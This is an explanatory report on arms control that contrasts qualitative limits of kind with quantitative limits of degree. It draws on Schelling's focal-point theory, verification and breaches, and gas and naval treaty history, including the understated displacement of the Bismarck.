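# Qualitative and quantitative limits in arms control, and how states hold their own commanders to them

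## What an arms limit is and what keeps it in force

An arms limit is a rule by which states restrict the weapons they own or how they use them. Some limits cap a quantity, as when New START, the last treaty on US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Others ban a weapon altogether, as the Chemical Weapons Convention bans poison gas. Governments have put such rules into treaties for more than a century, and in wartime they have also followed unwritten ones. The treaties are now weak. New START expired in February 2026, and two months later Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, found that nothing had replaced it.

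Arms control is broader than disarmament. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling (2005) argued that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants. To avoid it, they might need fewer weapons, different ones or even more. A missile submarine that can survive a surprise attack gives its owner less reason to fire first, so each side may be safer if the other has such submarines.

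### Possession and use, treaties and understandings

A limit on possession restricts what weapons a state makes, stores or deploys, while a limit on use lets the state keep a weapon but restricts what it does with it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 limited use. It prohibited gas in war, but several of its parties went on making and storing gas. When a committee of the world disarmament conference took up chemical weapons in 1932, the Soviet delegates objected to this gap. In a statement in the League of Nations' *Report to the General Commission* (1932), they called bans on use inadequate and asked for a ban on preparing for chemical war in peacetime. The committee still started from use because the chemicals, like much of the equipment, also had peaceful purposes and became weapons only when someone used them against an enemy.

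Whether a limit bans possession or use affects how it fails. A state can secretly break a ban on possession years before any war. The enemy usually sees when a state breaks a ban on use, but by then the state may have enough weapons stockpiled to keep using them.

A treaty has a text, signatures and often a procedure for complaints, while a tacit understanding has none of these. Each side holds back for as long as it sees the other doing the same. Schelling thought that Washington and Moscow already had several such understandings. Their bombers on patrol stayed behind certain lines. Neither side jammed the other's military communications, and both had stopped testing nuclear weapons without a signed agreement, until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. In limited wars they distinguished between sending an ally equipment and sending it troops. Almost all the examples he could find concerned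 use, as one would expect, since a rival can watch where bombers fly much more easily than it can count what sits in a warehouse.

Many limits fall somewhere between the two forms. The United States never ratified SALT II, the 1979 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear forces, but Mayhew and colleagues recount that both countries undertook to respect it as long as the other did. Governments sometimes prefer such loose arrangements. *How to control?*, a course text from EU Non-Proliferation eLearning, lists among the reasons speed, ease of exit and avoiding a fight over ratification. Ratified treaties leave less room for ambiguity and commit legislatures as well as leaders.

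### Why states keep limits that nobody enforces

No court or police force stands above the great powers. Strong states sometimes impose limits on weak ones through sanctions or air strikes, but no state can do this to the United States, Russia or China without suffering intolerable harm itself. Joint committees of the parties have heard complaints under these powers' treaties. The INF Treaty of 1987, under which Washington and Moscow gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, had such a committee. The committee could not settle the two sides' accusations against each other, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

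An arms limit depends mainly on reciprocity. Schelling wrote that the main sanction behind an arms agreement is the expectation "that each will abstain only if the other does". A limit therefore lasts only while each side prefers keeping it to losing it. That preference is not guaranteed, because each side would often do best by breaking the limit while the other kept it. The EU Non-Proliferation eLearning course uses game theory to make the same point, that states still have an incentive to cheat after they sign an agreement.

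A small sum shows what decides the matter. Suppose that a limit saves each of two rivals 10 units of cost and danger a year, compared with having no limit. Secret cheating would bring one of them an extra 30 units a year until the other noticed, and the limit would then collapse for good. Over twelve years, a cheat who escaped notice for one year would gain 30 and lose 110, so honesty would pay. A cheat who escaped notice for four years would gain 120 and lose 80. The break-even point is three years. In general, where *g* is the yearly gain from cheating, *l* the yearly loss once the limit has gone, *k* the years before discovery and *T* the whole period, a state does better to keep the limit if

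*g* × *k* < *l* × (*T* − *k*).

The figures are invented, and no government reasons so neatly, but the inequality shows how much depends on how quickly cheating is discovered. It also shows that reciprocity fails when cheating could win the whole contest, because later losses would not matter. The Nixon administration worried about this before its first nuclear talks with Moscow. According to its own account in *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT)*, officials studied how they would respond to a violation and whether they could do so in time.

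The response can come under a different agreement. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002, Russia responded that it would no longer honour its commitments under START II, a warhead treaty that had not yet come into force.

Besides reciprocity, revulsion and legal habit can restrain states. The 1932 committee wanted to outlaw germ warfare whether or not it met the conference's military criteria, because it found the practice odious. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland gave up anti-personnel mines under a treaty that Russia, the neighbour they feared, never joined. Revulsion and legal habit kept them to it for a decade or more, until the threat changed with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Some governments then reconsidered, and all five countries withdrew in 2025.

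### Verification and breach

Since so much depends on whether violations are discovered, most modern treaties provide for verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping the limit. Some of this evidence comes from national technical means, a state's own satellites, seismometers and other remote sensors, which it uses without entering the other's territory. The standard example is the American satellites that photographed Soviet missile silos. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute, observed that the phrase had been in treaties since 1972 and that no treaty defined it. American officials did not want to list their sensors, since a list would reveal some of them and might leave any it left out without legal protection. Soviet acceptance of photographic satellites was also a tacit understanding. Moscow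 objected to them until 1963, then dropped the objection without explaining why.

The other main source is on-site inspection, such as American inspectors' visits to Soviet missile bases under the INF Treaty. Mayhew and colleagues describe the system that developed in the 1980s. The parties first exchange data on every item the treaty covers, including its location. Inspectors then visit a declared site at short notice to check the data. Other inspectors watch surplus weapons being destroyed, or stay permanently at a factory to check what it produces. Some treaties also allow challenge inspections at places where there should be no such weapons. Inspectors do not need to count everything, because any false entry in the data could be exposed.

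A breach is covert if the violator can hope to hide it. Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, for example, came to light only in 1991 because international inspectors had been looking mainly at the sites Iraq declared. A breach is overt if the other side is certain to see it and recognise it as a violation. Exploding a nuclear weapon over an enemy's army would be an overt breach. A reprisal is a breach in response to another breach, as when Britain used gas at Loos in September 1915 after the German gas attack at Ypres that April.

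Breakout is a rapid build-up beyond a limit, either after leaving the agreement or after preparing in secret. During the Cold War, American strategists imagined the Soviet Union hiding 500 large missiles in ordinary-looking factory sheds and then revealing them in a surprise attack. SIPRI thought this absurd because each missile was 25 to 30 metres long, the work would take years and thousands of people, and any leak would ruin the plan. SIPRI proposed a working rule that the more a violation matters militarily, the harder it is to keep secret. The rule is persuasive for two countries that already had thousands of warheads each, because only an enormous violation would have changed the balance. It is weaker where arsenals are small or absent. Iraq was hiding something that mattered a great deal, and Schelling had warned in 1960 that cheating has larger consequences in a world with few arms.

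Even good evidence seldom settles whether a state has cheated. SIPRI sorted alleged violations into six kinds, and only one was a deliberate attempt to gain the military strength that the agreement was meant to prevent, such as Iraq's use of gas against Iran. The others included acts against the spirit of a treaty, honest differences over its wording, and suspicions based on misread data. A limit depends on the threat of reprisal, so a government cannot let every alleged violation pass, but retaliating for all of them will soon destroy the limit.

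### Three meanings of "qualitative"

The word "qualitative" has changed its meaning twice in the history of arms control. In April 1932 the Geneva conference approved what it called qualitative disarmament, a complete ban on selected classes of weapon. The classes were supposed to be chosen by kind, but when the conference tried to identify the most offensive guns and tanks, it ended up haggling over size. Hansard (1932) records that Britain proposed abolishing mobile guns above 155 millimetres. In a telegram of May 1932, *Acting Chairman of the American Delegation (Gibson) to the Secretary of State*, the American diplomat Hugh Gibson reported that the British wanted to class armoured fighting vehicles above 25 tons as offensive. The French put the line at about 70 tons, arguing that nothing lighter could attack permanent fortifications. A week later, according to the Auckland Star's *Land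 Armaments* (1932), the land committee admitted that it could not agree on the offensiveness of any weapon.

Naval diplomats used "quantitative" limitation to mean a cap on a fleet's total tonnage, and "qualitative" limitation to mean a cap on the displacement and guns of each ship. At the London conference of 1936, the American delegate Norman Davis argued that only caps on whole fleets were of real use, according to TIME's *Naval Conference*. The resulting treaty limited each battleship to 35,000 tons but set no fleet totals. Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, told the Senate that every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to continue fleet totals.

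In the Cold War, "qualitative" came to refer to technical improvement. SALT I, the American-Soviet agreement of 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but let both sides modernise them within set dimensions (Atomic Archive, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*). A year later Nixon and Brezhnev signed the *Basic Principles of Negotiations on the Further Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1974), which extended the talks to the "qualitative improvement" of weapons. In *Press Conference by Henry Kissinger (21 June 1973)*, Kissinger (1973) told reporters that this covered accuracy, throw-weight (the load a missile can carry) and multiple warheads on one missile. He said such improvements could upset the balance even if the numbers stayed much the same. Today's textbooks use the word in a similar way. The EU Non-Proliferation eLearning course applies "qualitative"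 to any restriction on a weapon's properties, with the range limits of the INF Treaty as its example.

From here on, this report uses "qualitative" and "quantitative" in Schelling's sense. In *Nuclear Weapons and Limited War*, an appendix to his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, he wrote that limits in war have to be "qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous" (Schelling, 1980). A qualitative limit draws its line at a difference of kind, such as a complete ban on a particular weapon, place or means. A quantitative limit draws its line at a point on a scale. A cap on the size, calibre or performance of each weapon is a characteristics limit, and it counts as quantitative here, although the admirals of 1936 called it qualitative.

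The tank, which has attracted proposals of almost every sort, shows how the usages divide.

| Rule for tanks | Older name for such a rule | Name from here on |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 20,000 on each side, as in the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe | Quantitative | Quantitative |
| None above 25 tons, the British line of 1932 | Qualitative, between the wars | Quantitative (a characteristics limit) |
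| None with a longer-ranged gun than present models | Qualitative, in the Cold War | Quantitative (a characteristics limit) |
| No tanks at all | Qualitative in 1932; quantitative, with the limit at zero, in the EU course | Qualitative |
| No tanks across a certain border | No settled name | Qualitative, and a limit on use |

Limits on modernisation can be quantitative or qualitative. A maximum range for tank guns is quantitative, while a ban on tanks that fire guided missiles would be qualitative. There is little reason to prefer a ceiling of 20,000 to one of 19,999 or 20,001. A total ban is arithmetically a ceiling of zero, but Schelling was interested in the clear distinction it draws between "none" and "some".

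### Governments and the people who hold the weapons

Whether a state keeps to an arms limit depends on many people besides the government that signed it, such as the officer with gas shells in his depot, the laboratory director with toxins in the freezer and the factory manager with an order to fill. Any of them may misread the rule, find it inconvenient or never hear of it. An unauthorised breach is a violation by a subordinate that the government did not decide on. Nixon and Brezhnev had this danger in mind in 1973, when each promised to keep taking measures against the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Schelling had already listed ease of enforcement on one's own commanders as one of the merits of a qualitative limit.

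Reciprocity makes the problem worse. The other side sees the shell land or the sample test positive, but it rarely sees the orders behind them. If it assumes the act was government policy and responds in kind, the limit can collapse over something neither government decided to do, even though both wanted to keep the limit.

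## Why limits of kind hold better than limits of degree

In Appendix A of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argued that a war stays limited because each side has some idea of what the other will tolerate, and that nuclear weapons of any size differed from other weapons in this respect. By the late 1950s, small nuclear weapons included depth charges, air-to-air rockets and weapons light enough for ground troops, and some strategists saw no reason to treat them differently from other artillery. Schelling did not dispute what they said about the weapons' effects, but he thought the difference lay in what each side expected the other to tolerate.

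### Bargaining without talking

Enemies at war can seldom meet to agree on rules, and might not trust each other if they did. Instead they bargain tacitly, by showing in their actions which limits they are prepared to keep. But both must settle on the same limit without discussing it. Schelling compared them to a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store without a plan for where to meet. Each has to go where the other will expect. Such a place is a focal point, an option that stands out, so two parties can each expect the other to choose it without discussion.

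He tried such puzzles on a sample he admitted was unscientific. When people had to call heads or tails and match a partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When they had to find a fellow parachutist somewhere on a map, seven out of eight went to the bridge. The puzzle closest to war had two commanders, each wanting as much land as possible without a clash. Each had to draw the line his troops would occupy without knowing the other's line, and any overlap or large gap meant a fight. Fourteen of the 22 people who played one commander drew their line exactly along the river, and so did 14 of those who played the other. The 15 who avoided the river drew 14 different lines. A road might have worked as well, but the map had several, and nobody could tell which one the other player had in mind.

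### "Some gas" and "no gas"

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling applied this to weapons. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints the main passages. An enemy can understand "no gas" without guessing, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. A government might use gas only on soldiers, only in defence, only in shells or only after a warning. Each of these rules makes some sense, so an enemy who has to guess has no reason to settle on one rather than another.

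The same goes for nuclear weapons. Schelling asked why a government that may use ten may not use eleven, or twenty, or a hundred, and why one that may hit airfields may not hit bridges. Zero is a stopping place in a way that ten is not. He pointed out that nobody would expect two air forces to observe a weight limit on ordinary bombs, whether of one ton, ten or fifty.

Borders work in a similar way. The ground a hundred miles north of the old Soviet-Iranian border is much like the ground a hundred miles south of it. But if Western troops had crossed that border, there was no second line further in where both sides could expect them to stop. If Moscow had let them through without a dramatic response, it would have conceded that its territory was open to a gradually expanding war. The Yalu, between Korea and Manchuria, was doubly distinctive because it was a river as well as a border. Even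 a parallel of latitude can serve as a limit, since it is on everybody's map. In *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling suggested that if the United States let the Soviet Union have California and then fought for Texas, it would be breaking an implied promise.

In Schelling's view, a limit in war gets its authority from what both sides expect, not from any physical fact about the weapon. His own appendix raises the objection, which an economist might make, that distinctions of kind are artificial. Equipment and soldiers are largely interchangeable in a campaign, so lending an ally aircraft may be as big a step as sending infantry. Schelling answered that in limiting war "tradition matters". Nobody proposes to ban bows and arrows, although they kill people, because everyone expects armies to use them whenever they are handy. Both sides have come to expect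 that nuclear weapons will not be used even when they would be handy.

Governments can therefore strengthen or weaken a limit. Schelling thought that suspending nuclear tests would strengthen the distinction between nuclear and other weapons, and that even discussing a suspension at length might do so. By the same reasoning, a government that wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons should weaken the distinction, for instance by using "nuclear dynamite" to move earth on construction projects in poor countries.

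### The three reasons

Appendix A gives three reasons for limits of this kind. Violations are easy to recognise. A government can easily enforce the limit on its own commanders. A breach is also "an overt and dramatic act", which exposes both sides to the danger that they will not find another limit.

Schelling gave these reasons unequal weight. He wrote that the matter was "not just" one of recognition and command, then spent most of the appendix on the symbolic reason. He discussed command in only half a sentence, without an example.

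The least obvious reason is symbolic. Suppose two armies observe a limit of a hundred gas shells a day. The hundred-and-first shell does no more harm than the hundredth, and an enemy who notices it can let it pass without conceding much. Under a rule of no gas, an enemy who ignores even the first shell accepts the use of gas. Both sides can see this in advance, and they can also see that if the rule fails, there is no obvious second limit to fall back on. Schelling thought the lack of a fallback strengthened the rule, because it gives each side a reason to fear the first breach.

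Qualitative limits are not always easier to check than quantitative ones. A state can break a ban on possessing gas by stockpiling it secretly, and some quantitative limits are easy to check because a navy cannot hide an extra battleship for long. Schelling was writing about limits on use, where breaches are usually in plain view.

### The prize exercise

Schelling proposed a game in which several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons. They may restrict the size of the weapons, the targets, the rate of fire or anything else, or they may write "no limits" or "no nuclear weapons". They win a prize only if they all write the same thing, so a wise or humane limit earns nothing unless the others also chose it. He predicted that people who chose simple, all-or-none limits would match other players, and that the rest would match few or none, but he reported no results.

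Some arithmetic shows what he had in mind. Suppose two players can think of 20 limits and find them all equally plausible. If both choose at random, they match one time in 20, or 5%. Now suppose that each player picks "none" with probability *p*, and that the remaining choices scatter evenly over the other *n* − 1 limits. The chance of a match is then

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² / (*n* − 1).

With *p* at 0.7 and *n* at 20, that comes to 0.49 + 0.005, or about half, almost all of it from both players picking "none".

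| How each player chooses | Chance that two players match |
|---|---|
| At random among 20 limits | 5% |
| "None" with probability 0.7, otherwise at random among 19 others | 49% |
| "None" with probability 0.7, otherwise at random among 199 others | 49% |
| Two conspicuous limits with probability 0.35 each, otherwise at random among 18 others | 25% |
| "None" with probability 0.9, otherwise at random among 19 others | 81% |

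Adding 180 more limits to the list makes no visible difference to the players who rely on "none", but it would cut the random players' chance of a match from 5% to 0.5%. Schelling saw the same thing happening with the weapons. As they came in more sizes and had more uses, any line short of a complete ban became harder to find. A second conspicuous limit, however, makes a match much less likely. If half the players who would have written "none" write "none on cities" instead, the chance falls to a quarter.

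The figures also show why a player might accept a limit he dislikes. If the other player picks "none" with probability 0.7, a player who also picks it has a 70% chance of the prize. If he picks any one of the other 19 limits, his chance is 1.6%. He would have to value his favourite about 44 times as highly as "none" for it to be worth picking.

The game leaves out two things that matter in war. Its players get nothing if they fail to agree, whereas a state that expects to win an unrestricted war may be content with no limits. The players also come from the same society, while enemies may have fewer landmarks in common. In another of Schelling's puzzles, most people who had to meet a stranger in New York went to the information booth at Grand Central Station, and he suspected they did so because he had asked them in New Haven, Connecticut.

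### What a written treaty changes

Tacit bargains can include little detail, because each side has to propose terms by acting on them. Diplomats with time and lawyers can be as detailed as they like. In the passages that Isegoria reprints, Schelling accepted that negotiators could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere and in any shape. He also remarked on how well countries followed the Red Cross conventions in the Second World War, which specified how to treat prisoners, declare an open city and mark a hospital roof. Even governments committing atrocities elsewhere followed many of these rules. The details caused no trouble because the parties had settled them before the war.

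A treaty tells both parties which limit to observe, much as a sign on a department-store wall tells lost customers to meet at the information booth. Once Washington and Moscow had written 1,550 warheads into New START, neither had to wonder whether the other was thinking of 1,500. Much of the case for qualitative limits therefore no longer applies when the parties can negotiate. This includes some of the symbolic reason, because they can also negotiate a replacement for a limit that fails. Violations are still hard to recognize, because a 1,551st warhead looks exactly like the 1,550th. Negotiators who want it to stand out have to add something, such as a tag on every permitted weapon.

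Numbers can be focal points too, and much of the evidence is Schelling's own. He observed that a negotiator who comes down from 60% to 50% can hold there, but one who comes down to 49% looks as if he will keep conceding. After the Second World War, oil royalties in the Middle East converged on an even split within a few years. Governments paid for UNRRA, the post-war relief agency, with a flat 1% of national product. Of 40 people who had to divide $100 without conferring, 36 claimed $50. Players also tended to leave things as they found them. In one game, two players held a marked sheet and a blank one, and won only if exactly one sheet was marked at the end. Most changed nothing, although this gave the larger prize to whoever held the marked sheet. Arms negotiators have used both kinds of focal point, equality in New START and the existing level in SALT I.

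Round numbers produced less agreement. When 41 people tried to name the same sum of money, 38 chose a power of ten, but there were so many to choose from that the largest group, at $1 million, had only 12 people.

Focal points on a scale can also move. Schelling asked pairs of players with incomes of $100 and $150 to share a tax of $25, and most settled on $10 and $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, players chose equal shares instead. Negotiators can exploit this by choosing which figures to discuss, and arms talks offer many, such as launchers, warheads, throw-weight and length of coastline. A limit of zero has an advantage here because it leaves both sides with no launchers, whichever ratio they favour.

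Whether a limit contains a number matters less than whether both sides will notice something that sets that number apart from those near it. Zero always stands out in this way, and parity and the existing level often do. The number 1,550 did not until New START made it the limit on deployed strategic warheads.

### Limits that favour one side

The obvious limit may not be fair. In one of Schelling's games, three players held the letters A, B and C, and to win anything they all had to write the letters in the same order. The player whose letter came first won $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Of the 16 people holding C, 14 wrote ABC, even though it put their own letter last. Schelling conceded that a complete ban on gas might also have been less impartial in its effect on the war than many of the partial limits he listed.

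In Cold War Europe, a rule of no nuclear weapons would have suited the Soviet Union, whose alliance had the stronger conventional forces. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, argues that American strategists never resolved this problem. They wanted neither side to have a reason to start a nuclear war, but they also wanted to protect places like West Berlin by threatening to start one. Gavin finds both aims in Schelling's books of the period and thinks they conflict.

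The most awkward document for this argument is a memorandum that Schelling wrote for President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of July 1961. It recommended that if the United States used nuclear weapons at all, it should use them mainly to convey resolve and raise the risk, and only secondarily to destroy targets. How Soviet leaders interpreted one weapon, a dozen or a hundred would matter most. A year earlier Schelling had argued that once any nuclear weapons were used, there was no natural place to stop. He had allowed in the appendix that a first use would open a second negotiation, over the role of nuclear weapons in this war and later ones, but he had not suggested where it might end. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official of the period, raised an objection in 1983 that amounts to Schelling's own question about ten weapons and eleven. He told an interviewer he thought that if one side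 used three, the other might use six and the first would reply with twelve, until somebody decided to strike first with everything.

Gavin also connects Schelling's ideas to the graduated American bombing of North Vietnam, which was meant to change Hanoi's behaviour by increasing the pain in measured steps. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* is more cautious about this connection, because the extent of Schelling's involvement remains unclear and he later denied having influenced policy. The campaign failed to end Hanoi's support for the insurgency. One could take this as evidence that messages sent through changes in degree are hard to read, although Hanoi may have understood the message and refused.

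Gavin's broader complaint is that the strategists of Schelling's generation misread history. They took 1914 and Pearl Harbor as proof that military technology could drag states into wars by accident or surprise. But most historians now think deliberate political decisions led to the First World War, and American leaders knew well before December 1941 that their demands made war with Japan likely. If Gavin is right, limits on weapons will prevent fewer wars than Schelling hoped. His criticism applies less to the appendix, which is about limiting a war after it has begun.

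### After the first breach

If a limit gets its authority from never having been broken, one breach might destroy it. Schelling wrote that a single use of nuclear weapons would discredit the limit on them "for all time". He regarded the Korean War as the decisive precedent, because the United States had nuclear weapons and fought for three years without using them. In the extracts on Isegoria, he adds that if Washington had wanted to be free to use them later, it would have had a strong case for using some in Korea even without a military need. President Johnson said in 1964 that no nation had used the bomb against another for "nineteen peril-filled years", and Schelling thought those years were themselves part of the reason for this restraint. The Korean precedent is less clear than this suggests, since Arms Control Wonk (2017) counts the war among the cases in which Washington used nuclear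 threats to try to make China stop fighting. But no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

The Korean War fits less well with the idea that one breach puts every other limit at risk. American aircraft did not bomb across the Yalu. The other side did not bomb the port of Pusan or attack American bases in Japan, and it left American ships alone apart from some fire from shore batteries. Schelling listed the entry of a new nationality among the lines that matter most in a limited war, and China crossed that line with a large army late in 1950. Although this was a limit of kind, it did not stop China, whose decision Schelling put down to military need because American forces were about to conquer the whole of Korea. The other limits survived for the remaining two and a half years of the war.

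In other cases, one side's breach led the other to break a limit too. When Syrian artillery, which had often exchanged fire with Israeli outposts, shelled civilians in late 1964, Israel broke its own habit of replying only from the ground and sent aircraft. After Ypres and Loos, both sides used gas until the armistice. But after the Geneva Protocol, the main European powers fought the Second World War without using gas on the battlefield. The treaty was only part of the reason. The limit on using nuclear weapons also developed after they had been used, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. So it is too strong to say that a broken limit is lost "for all time." It has little chance of recovery during the same war, but states can rebuild it afterwards, and a written text probably helps.

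A violator also suffers less from a breach when the other side has never firmly decided how to respond. The Russia analyst Nigel Gould-Davies dislikes the phrase "red line" because what states say they will not accept, and even what they believe, can change quickly. He cites President Obama, who in 2012 called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. In August 2013 the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with nerve gas. Although the rule was simple and the breach was obvious, Obama accepted a deal to remove Syria's chemical weapons instead of bombing.

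### Small encroachments

A state that does not want to break a limit openly can try to wear it away. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, defines salami tactics as a series of limited faits accomplis that win influence "without provoking major retaliation". A fait accompli is a gain that a state takes, betting that the victim will not fight to get it back. The article's cases range from the American annexation of Florida in the 1810s to Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine.

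Schelling illustrated how small violations can erode a limit with the example of a child told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Governments do the same by flying over a border or stopping a convoy. If the other side objects, they say it was an accident or that an officer acted without orders. If nobody objects, they do it again and claim it as a right. Schelling thought this works best where there is "no sharp qualitative division" between a small violation and a large one, because the intruder can start below the level that would provoke a response and increase the violations too gradually for anyone to notice.

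The best data on the subject concern land. Altman's MIT doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), covered every such land grab since 1918 and found that two-thirds targeted a grey area, meaning either a stretch of ambiguous border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. Schelling would have expected this. Most of the world's land is not in a grey area, so two-thirds is a striking share, but the thesis does not show that grey areas cause land grabs by themselves.

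Other figures are harder for Schelling to explain. Borders were his model of a limit that stands out, but states cross them to take land rather often. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* quotes a later count of 112 successful land grabs between 1918 and 2016, against 13 cases in which a public threat won territory. The victims don't usually treat the crossing as intolerable, either. In the briefing slides *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman (2018) counted 36 seizures of islands since 1918. Only one, in the Falklands, led to war, and no third party fired a shot for the victim.

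The thesis suggests that states respect a limit on shooting more firmly than they respect territorial boundaries. In its two case studies, the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis, each side took what it could without overtly firing on the other. The limit on shooting is a limit of kind. A state can often take an empty island without breaking it, which helps explain why islands change hands so easily.

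This is also why Altman recommends tripwires, small garrisons that are too weak to hold a place but can't be removed without killing the troops, like the Western forces in West Berlin. A tripwire replaces the question of how much land is worth a war with the question of whether to open fire. According to the slides, sending such troops can itself be a provocation. Schelling suggested that states unable to set up reliable tripwires could instead acquire a reputation for occasionally overreacting.

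Seizing small pieces of territory remains risky. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of Altman's new book, reports that his data now cover 175 attempts at conquest up to 2024. Attempts to take large territories have become rarer since 1945 while small ones have persisted, and miscalculated faits accomplis have started many of the wars since then. Land also differs from weapons, because a country can lose an uninhabited rock and carry on much as before, whereas the first gas shell or nuclear weapon changes what every soldier in the war has to prepare for.

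A patient opponent can still find ways around a weapons limit, even when it draws the line at a difference of kind. Altman and Miller examined the lines that states set when they try to stop another country from getting nuclear weapons. The line may be at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one, and each leaves the proliferator different ways to advance without incurring the full penalty. A test is obvious to other states, but a country can build a weapon in secret, or enrich uranium and say that it wants fuel for power stations. Schelling's child was also under an all-or-none rule, not to go in the water, and he got round it by arguing about the word "in".

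## How definitions decide whether a breach can be seen

Governments argue over what arms limits cover. A qualitative limit works only if both sides agree on what falls under it and each can tell from outside whether the other is complying. A quantitative limit also needs a definition of what it counts, and a shipyard can report 35,000 tons while building 42,000.

### Gas without projectiles

In July 1899 the powers at the first Hague peace conference adopted a one-sentence ban on gas. The ICRC's text of *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* bans the use of projectiles whose "sole object" is to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". This limit is qualitative because it contains no number. It applies only to projectiles, so it leaves out gas delivered any other way. Because spreading gas must be the projectile's "sole object", an army could claim that a shell which also throws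 splinters is legal.

On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along a six-kilometre front and let the wind carry the gas across no man's land. They used cylinders because chemical shells had not worked when the German army fired them in October 1914 and again at the Russians at Bolimów in January 1915, as 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* recounts. The one treaty that dealt specifically with gas covered only projectiles, and a cylinder that stays in its trench is not a projectile, so on a literal reading the first successful gas attack of the war did not break the treaty.

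The attack was easy to see, but it was hard to prove which rule it broke. *Gas Warfare in International Law* describes thick yellow smoke billowing from the German trenches at five in the afternoon. The British commander, Sir John French, accused Germany in a dispatch of breaking its Hague engagements, and the English jurist Coleman Phillipson called the attack unlawful under the 1899 declaration. German writers disagreed, and Vec (2017), in *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology, Blazing Nationalism and Militarism*, collected their arguments from the years after the war. Some held that the declaration did not apply, others that France had used gas first. One argument was that gas shells were lawful because their main purpose was to render the enemy harmless and spreading gas was only the means. The German war ministry described the chlorine cloud as an updated form of the old practice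 of smoking an enemy out. Vec found no German publication that called the attack illegal.

A second Hague rule, on land warfare, forbade "poison or poisoned weapons" without mentioning projectiles, so it might have covered the cylinders. But pre-war lawyers had mostly taken it to mean fouled wells and food, and the narrower rule on gas projectiles weakened it further. The French jurist Antoine Pillet, whose own country had been the victim, argued in 1918 that the ban on poison covered only liquids and solids because a separate text dealt with gas.

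Later drafters closed both loopholes. The Treaty of Versailles referred in 1919 to "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases and all analogous liquids, materials or devices", and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 used almost the same words. Neither text mentions projectiles or a weapon's purpose, so both apply whether the gas comes from a shell, a cylinder or an aircraft. The new wording left it unclear whether irritants such as tear gas were covered, which lawyers had already disputed under the 1899 text.

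### Tons on paper and tons in steel

The naval powers relied on numerical limits. The treaty printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, with separate totals for aircraft carriers. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches. Warships other than battleships and carriers could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry a gun above 8 inches.

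Some of these terms were easy to check. The treaty listed by name the battleships each country could keep, 18 of them American, 22 British and 10 Japanese. For the rest, the owner had to remove the guns, ammunition and conning tower, among other things, within six months, and sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target within eighteen months. A naval attaché could follow most of this from a quayside. At 41,200 tons, Britain's *Hood* was well over the limit for new ships, but there was no dispute about keeping it because it was on the list.

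The weight of a new ship was much harder to check. The treaty used "standard displacement", meaning the weight of a ship fully manned and ready for sea, with its guns, ammunition, provisions and fresh water, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. The blog Naval Gazing (2018) explains the exclusion of fuel as a compromise. If fuel had counted, an American ship would have been at a serious disadvantage against an Italian one of the same official size. But no ship ever put to sea in the condition the treaty described. An observer could estimate how deep a ship sat in the water, but would then have to subtract the weight of fuel he could not see.

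The German battleship *Bismarck* shows how much a navy could hide in this way. Germany had not signed the Washington treaty, but it had a naval agreement with Britain and claimed to observe the 35,000-ton limit. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Bismarck (1939); Warship; Battleship* puts the true figure at 41,700 tons, 6,700 over the limit. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the ship could carry 8,267 tons of fuel oil. The excess therefore weighed less than a full load of fuel.

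The treaty required each party to report the displacement and main dimensions of every new ship, but gave nobody the right to check them. In July 1936, according to the blog Weapons and Warfare, Germany told Britain that the *Bismarck* would have a beam of 118 feet and a draught of 26 feet. The beam was correct, but the real draught at standard displacement was about 28 and a half feet, so Germany had understated it by roughly 9%. British designers concluded from the broad beam and shallow draught that Germany meant the ship for the Baltic, and so for use against Russia. The false figure misled them about the ship's purpose as well as its size, although some naval intelligence officers had become suspicious by early 1937.

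Larger violations were harder to hide. Hitler had granted the navy two armoured ships of 10,000 tons in the 1934 budget, and these grew to an official 26,000 tons. In the Nuremberg transcript on the Battleship Bismarck Website, Erich Raeder, the former head of the German navy, agreed that any expert who sighted the ships at sea would notice the increase. His own lawyer asked the question, and it suited both men to suggest that the navy had not tried to deceive anyone, but the point is plausible. However, a foreign expert could sight such a ship at sea only after Germany had built it.

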